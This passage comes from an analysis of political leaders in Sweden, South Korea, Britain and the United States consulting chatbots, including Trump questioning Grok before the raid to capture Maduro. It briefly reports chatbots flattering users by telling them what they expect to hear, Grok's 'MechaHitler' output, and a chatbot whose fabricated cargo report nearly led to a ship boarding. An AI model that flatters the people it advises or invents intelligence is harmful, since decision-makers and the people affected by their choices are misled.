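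In the spring, the public could not check the claim. The government released a first batch of SAGE's papers on 20 March but did not publish the minutes until 29 May. By the autumn it was publishing minutes routinely, and those of 21 September appeared three weeks after the meeting. Johnson's critics could then compare his decision with the advice and demand that he explain the difference, as Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call* shows.

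Some members of the public blamed the advisers anyway. Van-Tam's family received death threats, and after two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, he needed police protection for nine months.

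## Leaders who say they consult chatbots: Sweden, South Korea and Britain

By the autumn of 2020, anyone in Britain could read SAGE's minutes and compare them with Boris Johnson's decisions. A leader who consults a chatbot also usually leaves a written record of the exact question and answer, but it normally stays in a private account. Three recent cases differ greatly in how much of this record the public has seen. Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, described the kinds of question he asks. Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, posted an answer without his question. The British government released both sides of several exchanges between its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and ChatGPT after a magazine requested them under freedom-of-information law.

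### Kristersson's second opinion

Kristersson told the Swedish business newspaper *Dagens industri*, in an interview published on 3 August 2025, that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. He named ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

The first question is factual, and an official could check the answer in an afternoon. The second is a request for help with a choice. It is a fairly sensible question for a chatbot that tends to agree with its user, because it invites objections to the government's plan. But a chatbot can argue fluently against a good plan as well as a bad one, so the prime minister would still have to judge the objections himself.

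Kristersson said the chatbots did not replace political decisions, according to Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025). His spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, added that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used the answers as a rough guide.

Critics doubted the answers were good enough even for that. Signe Krantz, a columnist at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, objected that chatbots often tell users what they expect to hear, and that correcting their mistakes can take longer than starting from scratch (Jacobs, in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots*). Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said that the more Kristersson relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk that he would trust it too much. Croesus made a similar mistake when he trusted the oracles about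 a war after testing whether they could tell that he was boiling a tortoise.

Others objected to sending information about a government's thinking abroad. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned about leaks of sensitive data. Jakob Ohlsson, an AI consultant, pointed out that Kristersson controlled neither the company nor the servers, and that harmless-looking questions might let an adversary work out the government's strategy. Samuelsson's assurance does not fully address this last concern, because a prime minister who asks three times in a week how other countries have handled early elections has revealed something even if the questions contain no secrets.

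In *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, Tavares (2025) argues that governments should replace consumer chatbots with purpose-built systems that draw on verified data and keep an audit trail. He runs a company that uses AI to analyse policy, so he has a commercial interest in this advice. An audit trail would still be useful because it would record the questions and answers, which are missing from the Swedish case.

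Dignum also made the most widely repeated objection, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Swedes don't vote for the finance ministry's economists either, so, as with Choi Soon-sil in South Korea, the objection is strongest if the adviser gains real authority, for example by determining which options the prime minister considers. A minister can replace an economist who leaves out an option, but a foreign company can change how its chatbot answers without telling the Swedish government, and the prime minister may not notice.

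Jacobs reports that *Dagens industri* and other outlets cautiously supported Kristersson, and quotes one writer who argued that politicians who use a technology understand it better than those with only theoretical knowledge. This is a good reason for a prime minister to try chatbots, but he could learn just as much by asking them about policies he was not deciding. His supporters also accepted that he should not take the answers as absolute truth.

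Kristersson has since come closer to his critics' view of the technology. In 2026, when he announced plans for a Swedish-language model, he said that language models carry history and values and affect how people interpret and rank information, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai. He called a model developed in Sweden a "strategic capability". The director of a foundation involved in the project said it would build on existing models, so it may inherit some of their tendencies.

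His administration has also acted on the worry about data. On 26 October 2026, the Government Offices, which include the prime minister's own office, blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers (bzh.life, *У Швеції заблокували ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп'ютерах урядовців*). Officials feared that staff would enter sensitive information into services that had no data-protection agreement with the government (Rotaru, 2026, *Suedia interzice utilizarea ChatGPT şi a modelului Claude pe computerele de serviciu*). Staff can still use Microsoft's Copilot, which has such an agreement, and some can reach ChatGPT and Claude through an approved platform. The agreement deals with confidentiality, but Microsoft is an American company too, and Copilot can also flatter a prime minister or get a fact wrong.

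In the remarks newspapers reported, Kristersson did not name any decision that a chatbot had changed. Without a saved exchange and a policy draft from before it, outsiders cannot tell whether a second opinion changed a policy or only reassured him about it.

### "I asked Gemini"

Lee's use of a chatbot is easier to date. In early October 2026, South Korea replaced its prosecutors' office with two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. The heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from Cabinet meetings because they might have to investigate the people there. Lee had wanted them to attend since January. The investigation agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting on 20 October, and the opposition complained that this threatened his independence.

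The next day Lee posted a reply on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* describes how opposition politicians then asked Google's chatbot their own questions and published the results. The table lists the main exchanges.

| Who asked | The question, as far as the public knows it | Gemini's answer, as the politician reported it |
|---|---|---|
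| President Lee | Unknown | Keeping the two chiefs out contradicts the law that places their agencies under the president |
| Kim Jae-won, People Power Party | Could attendance undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations? | It could create the impression of compromised independence |
| Na Kyung-won, People Power Party | Unknown | Using the president's supervisory power to justify attendance could threaten neutrality |
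| Yoon Sang-hyun, People Power Party | Something about the agency chief's attendance, exact words unknown | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
| Jang Dong-hyeok, leader of the People Power Party | Something about Lee's own criminal trials, which stopped when he took office | "Of course they should resume" |

The answers from Lee and Kim Jae-won could both be true, even though they seem contradictory, because a practice can be legal and still look bad. Lee's answer is mainly about whether the law puts the agencies under the president, and Kim's is about whether their chiefs' presence might look bad. Kim's question was also easy to answer with a yes, since almost any contact between a president and an investigator *could* undermine somebody's confidence.

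The clearest example of a loaded question came from Joo Jin-woo, another opposition politician, who published images of three questions he had put to Gemini. Song describes them in *野, 李대통령 '제미나이 국정'에 십자포화…"AI에 조속히 정권 이양하라*. Joo asked what would happen if a president pardoned or released his accomplices, whether a president could single out citizens on social media and block them, and whether he could play golf during a disaster. According to Joo, Gemini answered that a president must do none of these things and that doing them could be grounds for impeachment. The word "accomplices" assumes that the president has committed a crime, and Gemini could give Joo the answer he wanted without accusing Lee of anything.

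Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The text Lee posted gives this some support. According to the newspaper Segye Ilbo, it described the case against attendance as unconstitutional obstinacy and sophistry, and critics as wanting to turn the agencies into a sanctuary beyond democratic control. This reads like a reply to an opponent, and a neutral question about the law would probably have produced a milder answer. Lee may have asked for a rebuttal, or pasted in his critics' argument and asked what was wrong with it. Park Soo-young, another opposition politician, claimed that Lee had pressed Gemini until it agreed, but offered no evidence.

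The published answers do not prove that framing caused the difference. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and earlier messages can affect later answers. Politicians also had no reason to publish an answer that helped the other side. Like an Assyrian king who resubmitted a plan after a bad omen, they could keep asking until they got an answer they liked. A fair test would put each question to Gemini many times, in fresh conversations, and count how often it gives each answer. Nobody can run this test on Lee's question unless he publishes it.

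Some politicians also went further than the answers they got from chatbots. OhmyNews' *이재명 AI 답변에 보수야권 "대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸자"* points out that part of Na's answer was conditional: if a president used his supervisory power to pressure individual investigations, that could be an abuse of power or grounds for impeachment. Na then dropped the condition and declared that attendance itself was an impeachable abuse of power.

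Human experts explained the law more clearly. Baek, Kim and Hong interviewed several for *李대통령 인용한 AI의 '배석불가는 위헌적 억지'...법조계 물어보니*. Choi Hyun-sun, a professor of public administration, thought the president's supervisory power allowed the chiefs to attend. Cha Jin-a, a law professor at Korea University, agreed that the chair of the Cabinet could call them in, but said they had no duty or automatic right to attend. She wanted to keep the old custom because it protected trust in investigations.

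Lee therefore seems to have been right that attendance is legal. But the provision Gemini cited says that the heads of important agencies *may* attend, so leaving them out does not violate it. Someone can accept the law and still think their attendance unwise. Gemini's answer presented the permission as something close to an obligation, and Lee posted it to refute his critics.

On 22 October, Lee's senior secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, denied that the president was relying on AI to run the country. Sung said that Lee had only checked facts about the law and "was not asking AI about how to govern". Lee gave a slightly different account. In a post that OhmyNews reproduces, he said he already knew the answer and had quoted Gemini to show his critics how elementary their mistake was. This is plausible, since Lee is a former lawyer. On that account, he used the exchange more to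 justify his position than to find facts.

The advice almost certainly did not change the decision. Lee had favoured attendance for months, and the agency's chief had already been to a meeting when the post appeared. Sung said that attendance reflected the president's own philosophy and will. The weight of advice is undefined in a case like this, because the formula gives 0 ÷ 0 when an adviser offers exactly the view the leader started with and the leader keeps it.

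Yoon drew much the same distinction when he said that using AI as a reference is entirely different from using it to dismiss the public's concerns. He then cited Gemini's answer at a parliamentary hearing, perhaps to show how little such an answer proves. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, jokingly asked why the country should not replace the president with Gemini. But the president had used Gemini's apparent neutrality to make his own opinion look like an outside judgment, and Gemini had gained no power over the decision.

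Lee's post at least let his opponents challenge the answer on the same day. Donald Trump, by contrast, told reporters that he uses AI but did not want to say how, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. Lee's less public use of chatbots may matter more than the Gemini post, because he can see their answers before he has made up his mind. Before he took office, he said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

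### Peter Kyle's prompts

Kyle is the only one of the three whose questions and the chatbot's answers are both public. In January 2025 he told PoliticsHome, in *Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak*, that he would hold himself personally accountable if AI tools made mistakes in public services. He had also said that he used ChatGPT in his job, and someone soon requested his entire history with the chatbot.

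His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that DSIT said the history included personal material. *New Scientist* magazine then asked only for what Kyle had written in an official capacity, and on 11 March the department released seven questions with their answers.

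DSIT's *Response* (2025) reproduces them in full. Kyle asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and which of ChatGPT's suggestions had the most listeners. He asked it to explain antimatter and "quantum", and asked twice what "digital inclusion" means (the effort to make sure everyone can get online and use digital services). He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI.

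Most of these are requests for facts that Kyle could have looked up in a reference book, and his officials could easily have corrected a mistake. He did ask for a recommendation on podcasts, but little depended on it. When he asked which show was the most popular, ChatGPT replied that listener figures were not public, recommended two shows and gave a download total for only one of them.

The two questions about digital inclusion show how much an answer can vary when the meaning of the question barely changes. Kyle first asked what the term meant, and the answer listed five elements, including websites that people with disabilities can use. When he asked for "the definition", he got a paragraph that did not mention disability. Either answer would be adequate in conversation, but a minister who copied the second answer into a policy paper might leave out a group the policy was meant to help.

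Kyle's question about small businesses came closest to policy. He assumed that they were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT agreed and gave ten reasons, including cost, a lack of skills and uncertainty about the return on investment. It offered no figures or sources and did not rank the reasons, so Kyle could not tell which mattered most. It then suggested five kinds of solution, including government grants and training programmes, although he had asked only for causes.

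If a trade association for AI companies had sent Kyle the same list, he would have known to allow for its interests. OpenAI also gains when more businesses use AI, though nothing in the exchange shows that it designed ChatGPT to favour subsidies, and many independent economists might have made similar suggestions. According to Eastern Eye, the department said that ChatGPT did not replace policy advice from officials. The release contains no evidence that the answer changed any policy, but it also leaves out what Kyle thought before he asked, what he did afterwards and the dates of the conversations.

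### What British requests can and cannot find

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the freedom-of-information law, has confirmed that the law covers such conversations. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* explains that if staff at a public body use AI for work, the public can request both the prompts and the answers. If the tool stores old conversations, officials must search it when a request covers them. Inaccurate answers are not exempt, which matters because the public may most need to see answers that misled a minister.

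Requests made after the one for Kyle's prompts produced much less. In March 2025, someone asked for the official prompts of four more ministers in his department, including Patrick Vallance, who had co-chaired SAGE during the pandemic. DSIT confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it because separating it from other material would be too much work. On the same day, the department told another person that it held no transcripts of ministers' ChatGPT conversations through government email accounts. Both replies could be true if ministers used other accounts, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that ministers were not using ChatGPT at all. In May, DSIT also refused a wider request for the chatbot records of all British ministers.

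When a member of the public asked about a use of ChatGPT, the Home Office replied that it held no information on it. The ICO accepted this in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), but only on the balance of probabilities. The law applies to recorded information that a public body holds, so it is little help with a conversation that no longer exists.

A further request, dated 23 April 2026, concerned Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The government replied that neither had used a chatbot for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, Tech.eu reports. Both use AI privately, and the *Telegraph* reports that Narayan uses ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. It isn't obvious whether an AI minister who reads about AI is doing so privately or on ministerial business. The distinction matters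 more since July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promoted Narayan to the cabinet.

The government's reply also described how AI output can reach ministers who never open a chatbot. It said officials were using a range of AI tools to support the work that Kendall and Narayan directed. One of these, Consult, helped analyse more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. A request for a minister's own prompts would not reveal this use, but a minister who reads the resulting summary depends on what the software included, much as an Assyrian king depended on the scholar who condensed reports from across the empire.

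## Two American cases: the 2025 tariff formula and Grok before the raid on Venezuela

Lee Jae Myung published the answer he got from Gemini, and the British government published both sides of Peter Kyle's exchanges with ChatGPT. Donald Trump's administration has released nothing comparable. In April 2025 it set tariffs on most of the world with a formula that several chatbots could also produce, and some observers concluded that a chatbot had supplied it. In October 2026, Time magazine reported that Trump had questioned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, about Venezuela shortly before he ordered a raid to seize the country's president. There is testimony that a chatbot was used only in the Venezuela case.

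### How the tariff formula worked

On 2 April 2025, Trump held up a chart in the White House Rose Garden listing "reciprocal" tariffs on dozens of trading partners. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade negotiations, published the formula behind the chart:

change in tariff = (*x* − *m*) ÷ (*ε* × *φ* × *m*)

Here *x* is the value of American exports to a country and *m* is the value of imports from it. *ε* is how strongly imports respond to their price, and *φ* is how much a tariff raises that price. USTR set *ε* at 4, so a 1% rise in price would cut imports by 4%. It set *φ* at 0.25, so a 10% tariff would raise prices by 2.5%. Under USTR's own definition, *ε* should have been −4 because imports fall when prices rise, but USTR left out the minus sign.

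Under these assumptions, a 10% tariff raises prices by 2.5%, which cuts imports by 10%. The two elasticities multiply to 1 and cancel out. With the sign corrected, this leaves:

tariff = (*m* − *x*) ÷ *m*

The formula amounts to the US trade deficit with a country divided by US imports from it. In 2024 the United States bought about $28.1 billion of goods from Indonesia and sold it about $10.2 billion, a deficit of $17.9 billion. Dividing 17.9 by 28.1 gives 64%. Trump's chart presented this as the tariff Indonesia charged the United States, including currency manipulation and trade barriers, although Indonesia's average tariff was about 8%. Trump then halved the figure as a discount, so Indonesia's new rate was 32%. Countries that bought more from the United States than they sold to it got a minimum rate of 10%.

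The journalist James Surowiecki worked out the division from the chart the same evening. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that officials had actually calculated tariff and non-tariff barriers, and pointed to the published formula. But the formula contains no data on any country's barriers and gives the same result as Surowiecki's division.

Brent Neiman, an economist whose research USTR had cited, objected that he and his colleagues had found a value of about 0.95 for *φ*, not 0.25. With 0.95, the elasticities multiply to 3.8. Indonesia's 64% falls to about 17%, and halving that gives 8%, so Indonesia's tariff would have been the 10% minimum, roughly a third of the tariff that 0.25 produced.

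### Did a chatbot supply it?

Within hours of the announcement, users of X were asking chatbots for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would put the United States on an even footing in trade. The writer Rohit Krishnan reported that models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all gave the same answer. The Verge, a technology news site, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a question closer to the government's own wording, about reducing each bilateral deficit to zero. All four suggested some version of dividing the deficit by imports, and Grok and Claude also suggested halving the result.

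The administration gave a different account. A White House official told reporters that the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, had calculated the figures. The Washington Post reported that officials had prepared several options and that Trump chose the simple formula himself. It could not establish who had proposed the formula, but noted that it resembled a method that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had published during the first administration. The list of tariffs included some islands inhabited mainly by penguins. When CBS asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whether AI had generated the list, he said no and explained that exporters might route goods through any territory left off it.

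These denials come from people with an obvious interest in making the policy look carefully prepared, and Desai's claim about barriers was misleading. But the chatbots' answers are weak evidence too. Anyone who wants a quick way to calculate a deficit-removing tariff from two published numbers is likely to divide one by the other. The users who tested the chatbots already knew the administration's answer, and asking for an "easy" method ruled out most alternatives. One widely shared prompt included a minimum tariff of 10%. A chatbot that searched the web after the announcement could also have found the formula in the news.

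Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that officials got the formula from a chatbot. Suppose also that officials would arrive at this formula 90% of the time with a chatbot and 50% of the time without one. Learning that the chatbots agree with the policy should then raise the estimate to only 31%. Agreement among four chatbots adds little, because developers train them on much of the same text.

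The mistake over *φ* doesn't show whether the formula came from a chatbot either. Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, two economists at the American Enterprise Institute, thought that officials had used a figure for shop prices instead of one for import prices. Either a chatbot or an economist might confuse the two. A dated prompt, or a draft from before anyone consulted a chatbot, would be much better evidence, but neither has become public.

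Even if a chatbot supplied the formula, someone in the administration had to decide that a trade deficit measures how badly another country is cheating. That was the most important assumption in the policy, and Trump had complained about trade deficits for decades before chatbots existed. He signed the order, and on 9 April, after financial markets fell sharply, he suspended the higher rates for most countries for 90 days.

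### What Trump reportedly asked Grok

Eric Cortellessa reported the Venezuelan case in Time on 1 October 2026. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the main passage. Musk, who had left his job cutting government spending months earlier, returned to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a secret meeting. Trump spent hours there asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok's answer described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and said that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate if he fell.

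American forces seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took them to New York. Time reported that celebrations followed and that Trump, according to officials, "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

The report of Grok's answer rests on one anonymous official, whose motives are unknown. Time paraphrased the question and answer, so nobody outside the room knows the exact wording, who typed it, or what Trump had asked just before. These details matter because Grok's answers depend on everything in the conversation. More than one official described Trump's good opinion of Grok, but Time placed that opinion after the raid and the celebrations, so it may reflect how he felt once the forecast seemed to have come true rather than how much he trusted Grok in December.

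Later accounts made the exchange sound more decisive. According to a TechCrunch headline, Grok encouraged Trump to capture Maduro. But in the passage from Time, Grok gave Trump the forecast he asked for and did not recommend anything. A forecast can push a leader towards a choice, but Trump could have heard that Venezuelans would celebrate and still decided that the raid was too dangerous.

### Three readings of Grok's influence

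The argument that the conversation influenced the raid depends heavily on timing, since the two were only weeks apart. But Trump's pressure on Maduro began much earlier. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on the day of the raid that it followed months of planning and rehearsal, and that the force was ready by early December.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Trump says publicly that he will not rule out a "military option" in Venezuela |
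| March 2020 | American prosecutors charge Maduro with drug-trafficking offences, and the government offers $15 million for information leading to his arrest |
| 7 August 2025 | The reward, already raised to $25 million, goes up to $50 million |
| 2 September 2025 | Trump announces the first strike on a boat from Venezuela |
| 15 October 2025 | Trump confirms that he has authorised covert CIA action in Venezuela |
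| 13 November 2025 | The Pentagon names its campaign in the region Operation Southern Spear |
| Early December 2025 | The force for the raid is ready, according to Caine |
| December 2025, day unknown | Trump questions Grok |
| 16 December 2025 | Trump orders a blockade of oil tankers under American sanctions |
| 3 January 2026 | American forces capture Maduro |

The first reading is that Grok changed the decision. The table does not rule this out, because the military prepares many operations that presidents never order, and Trump could still have said no in late December. If his main worry was that Venezuelans would fight an American intervention, Grok's confident answer that they would celebrate might have removed it. But no official has described such a worry or said that Trump changed his mind after the meeting. Nothing in the raid matches Grok's answer as closely as Nicias's delay at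 Syracuse matched the seers' "thrice nine days", and Caine attributed the final timing largely to the weather.

The second reading, that Grok reinforced what Trump already wanted to do, fits the evidence better. He asked about Maduro's capture after months of preparation for it and got an encouraging answer. A leader can become more confident in a plan without changing it, and he may then stop looking for objections. The question and answer in Time contain no sign that Trump asked what could go wrong, including how many people would die or who would govern afterwards. Dozens of people died in the raid, and Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

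The raid may have affected later decisions more than Grok's answer affected the raid. RTVI's *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok* summarises Time's view that the operation convinced Trump that bold moves succeed where caution has failed, and that the attack on Iran then showed how quickly such confidence can become overconfidence. This is a journalist's interpretation of the effect of the raid's success, and it does not address the quality of the chatbot. If Trump credited Grok with part of that success, he would have had less reason to check its answers the next time.

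The conversation may also have made no difference. Maduro's unpopularity was well known. Tallies that the opposition published after the 2024 election showed its candidate winning by about two to one, and the opposition leader María Corina Machado had been urging stronger American pressure. Trump's human advisers could have told him the same thing, and probably did. Reports of Trump's reaction do not show whether Grok reinforced his view or had no effect, because he might have admired a clever answer he did not need. Both explanations are considerably more likely than the claim that Grok changed his decision. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an agency report in The Korea Times, states that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

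### Why one good forecast proves little

If Trump did come to think Grok was ingenious because it correctly predicted that Venezuelans would celebrate, he concluded too much from one easy question. Suppose a well-informed adviser would have predicted celebrations 95% of the time, and an adviser who knew only Maduro's general reputation would have done so 85% of the time. Someone who initially thought Grok was equally likely to be either kind of adviser should raise the chance that it was well informed from 50% to only about 53% after a correct forecast, because both kinds would usually have got this question right.

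Grok's reported answer was also very hard to prove wrong. It predicted that "many" people would "likely" celebrate, without saying how many or where. Almost eight million Venezuelans had left the country, so crowds in Miami or Santiago could have made the prediction true even if no one in Caracas celebrated.

Accounts differ on whether people in Venezuela celebrated the raid. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* relays a report that Venezuelans celebrated in large numbers across the country. A letter to Trump from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) mentions only exiles in the United States celebrating. Many reporters found the streets of Caracas quiet in the first days after the raid, but this is poor evidence of what people there felt, because an emergency decree had ordered the police to arrest anyone who supported the attack.

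The evidence for Grok's forecasting is also selective, because Trump asked it questions for hours and the public has heard about only one forecast, which seemed to come true. Grok may have made others that failed, or that nobody will be able to check for years, such as how historians will judge his presidency. Diviners likewise benefited because people remembered their successes. To judge Grok as a forecaster, the White House would need a list of its predictions, recorded in advance with probabilities, including some on questions whose answers were not already widely expected.

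### An adviser with an owner in the room

Musk owned the company that made Grok, and he was present while Trump consulted it. He could have suggested questions, explained the answers, or made it awkward to doubt them. An official who brings the president a consultant's report is at least a different person from the consultant.

Musk had also publicly supported Maduro's opponents during the disputed 2024 election, and Maduro had ordered a ten-day block on X, which Musk owns. Grok's answer therefore suited its owner, but most independent analysts would also have called Maduro repressive and unpopular, so the answer isn't evidence that anyone had tampered with Grok.

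Raskin and Garcia, the two Democrats who wrote the letter to Trump, emphasise a different interest, Musk's business in China. His car company, Tesla, earned $4.7 billion there between April and June 2026, about 17% of its revenue for the quarter, and China was one of Maduro's closest allies. This is a fair reason to worry about Musk's influence on foreign policy in general, but it does not explain Grok's reported answer, because an owner anxious to please China would presumably have wanted Grok to discourage the raid.

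The stronger concern is that an owner can alter how a chatbot answers without its users knowing. The letter's main example is from July 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after Musk had changed it to give less "politically correct" answers. Musk probably did not intend that result, but it shows that a change made for one purpose can alter answers on other subjects. A president could not easily detect a subtler change in how Grok describes a foreign government.

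The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster* relays a Wall Street Journal report that two U.S. agencies had reviewed Grok and found problems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, found that biased data or outside interference could influence Grok too easily. The National Security Agency judged it a bigger security risk than Claude in a 2024 review. Ed Forst, a senior GSA official, raised the concerns, which reached the White House, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, called an xAI executive. The New Republic does not date the call, so it is unclear whether Trump's staff knew of the warning when he questioned Grok.

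The government kept buying Grok anyway. The Pentagon had signed a contract covering it in July 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Treasury and the health department also use Grok to some extent, though it has had limited success with federal workers. In February 2026, a coalition of more than 30 public interest groups told the White House budget office that Grok failed the administration's own standards for AI systems.

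Musk also needs decisions from the president, whom he was advising through Grok. His company SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House's voluntary AI safety accord in September 2026. It and other companies met officials on 3 December to discuss carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of this shows that Grok's answers favour Musk, but a human adviser with as much at stake would normally have to declare that interest, and the president would know to allow for it.

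### The demand for Trump's prompts

Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, sent their letter on 28 October 2026. They argued that under the Presidential Records Act, the United States owns anything Trump or his staff typed into a chatbot for official purposes, along with the chatbot's replies. Congress passed the act in 1978, after Watergate, to end presidents' ownership of their official papers. The letter covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok.

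The House Democrats asked for a closed briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* lists their questions, including whether AI companies can keep White House prompts or train models on them, and what stops staff from entering classified information. They also asked about Trump's use of chatbots in the company of outsiders such as Musk.

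The security questions are reasonable because, if Time's account is right, Trump discussed the capture of Maduro with a commercial chatbot while the raid was still secret. Anyone with access to the records might have learned from his question alone what he was considering.

The letter's complaint that Trump "consulted Grok—but not Congress" is less convincing. Whether a president needs permission from Congress to attack another country doesn't depend on whom else he consults. The constitutional objection would have been just as strong if Trump had consulted only generals.

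The letter argues that AI advice is dangerous, citing a military mistake that CNN revealed in September (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had combined secret and public material and misidentified the cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* adds that the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report. It is not known which chatbot the analyst used.

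Commanders believed the report. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at it more closely and called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Like the KGB's cables from London, the report no longer showed where its claims came from when it reached the people who had to act. None of these accounts shows that the report reached Trump or his cabinet, so it is evidence about military advice rather than presidential decisions. The letter also cites a deadly American strike on an Iranian school, which Bloomberg linked to overreliance on AI, but nobody has established that Grok played a part in either case.

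### What happened after the deadline

A White House official told Politico that "the White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law". That statement leaves open which records the White House thinks the law requires it to keep. Earlier, in April 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, as House Democrats' Litigation Task Force notes, and the White House adopted a new records policy. A spokeswoman quoted by Good Morning America promised only that "important records" would be kept.

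Historians and the watchdog group American Oversight sued. On 20 May a federal court ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers to comply with the Act in full. DRG News's (2026) summary of the order does not list Trump among those it binds. If an aide typed the questions to Grok, the aide's duty to keep them is fairly clear. If Musk typed them on his own phone while Trump talked, lawyers could argue about whether the president had "created or received" a record. Questions about Trump's legacy might count as personal. The only full copy of the conversation could then be on the servers of Musk's company.

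The deadline of 11 November passed with no public sign of a briefing. By then the Democrats had won the midterm elections, and the dispute had shifted to their wider plans for investigating the administration. In a letter dated 9 November, the White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia that these efforts "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Legal experts broadly rejected that claim, according to Texas Public Radio's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026).

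The following week, Garcia sent a new round of letters telling more than a dozen of Trump's relatives and allies to keep their documents. He grouped his targets under family corruption, corporate corruption, misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security and the Epstein files. He had no category for chatbots, which suggests Trump's prompts had become a lower priority, at least for the moment.

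The Democrats can only request a record of the conversation until they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, exactly a year after the raid. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that they will then be able to issue subpoenas. A committee could demand the record from Musk's company as well as from the White House. A transcript would show what Trump asked and whether Time's source remembered the answer correctly, but historians would still need evidence of what Trump intended to do before he asked.

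## AI systems given official posts in the United Arab Emirates, Albania and Romania

Donald Trump reportedly questioned Grok in private, but Grok had no position in his government. Three other governments have given or promised AI systems official roles. Romania's prime minister named one an honorary adviser in 2023, Albania's prime minister called another a minister in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to give a third an advisory seat in its Cabinet from 2026. These titles show how the governments want people to see the systems, but they are poor evidence of how much the systems decide.

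### The Emirati Cabinet's 32 advisers

On 20 June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced on X that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* quotes the post. The system would also advise the Ministerial Development Council, which reviews proposals before they reach the Cabinet, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes these board seats in the present tense but gives no example of the system's advice.

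On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, which consists of 32 specialised AI advisers. Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, does not explain how this relates to the earlier system, so it is unclear whether an AI adviser had been at work since January or only began in September.

Most of the work the government describes takes place before a meeting. The software estimates the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compares it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and recommends what to do. It also links the proposal to relevant past decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). After the meeting, it tracks around the clock whether departments carry out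 ministers' decisions. Its role during the meeting is the least clear. In 2025 Sheikh Mohammed promised immediate analysis of the councils' decisions, but the government has not described a minister asking the system a question during a meeting.

On the same day, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from the Advisor and agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of steps on its own. The stated aims are continuity and speed. The official phrase "within a governed framework" could describe software that only drafts the text of decisions ministers have already made, or software that settles routine matters between meetings.

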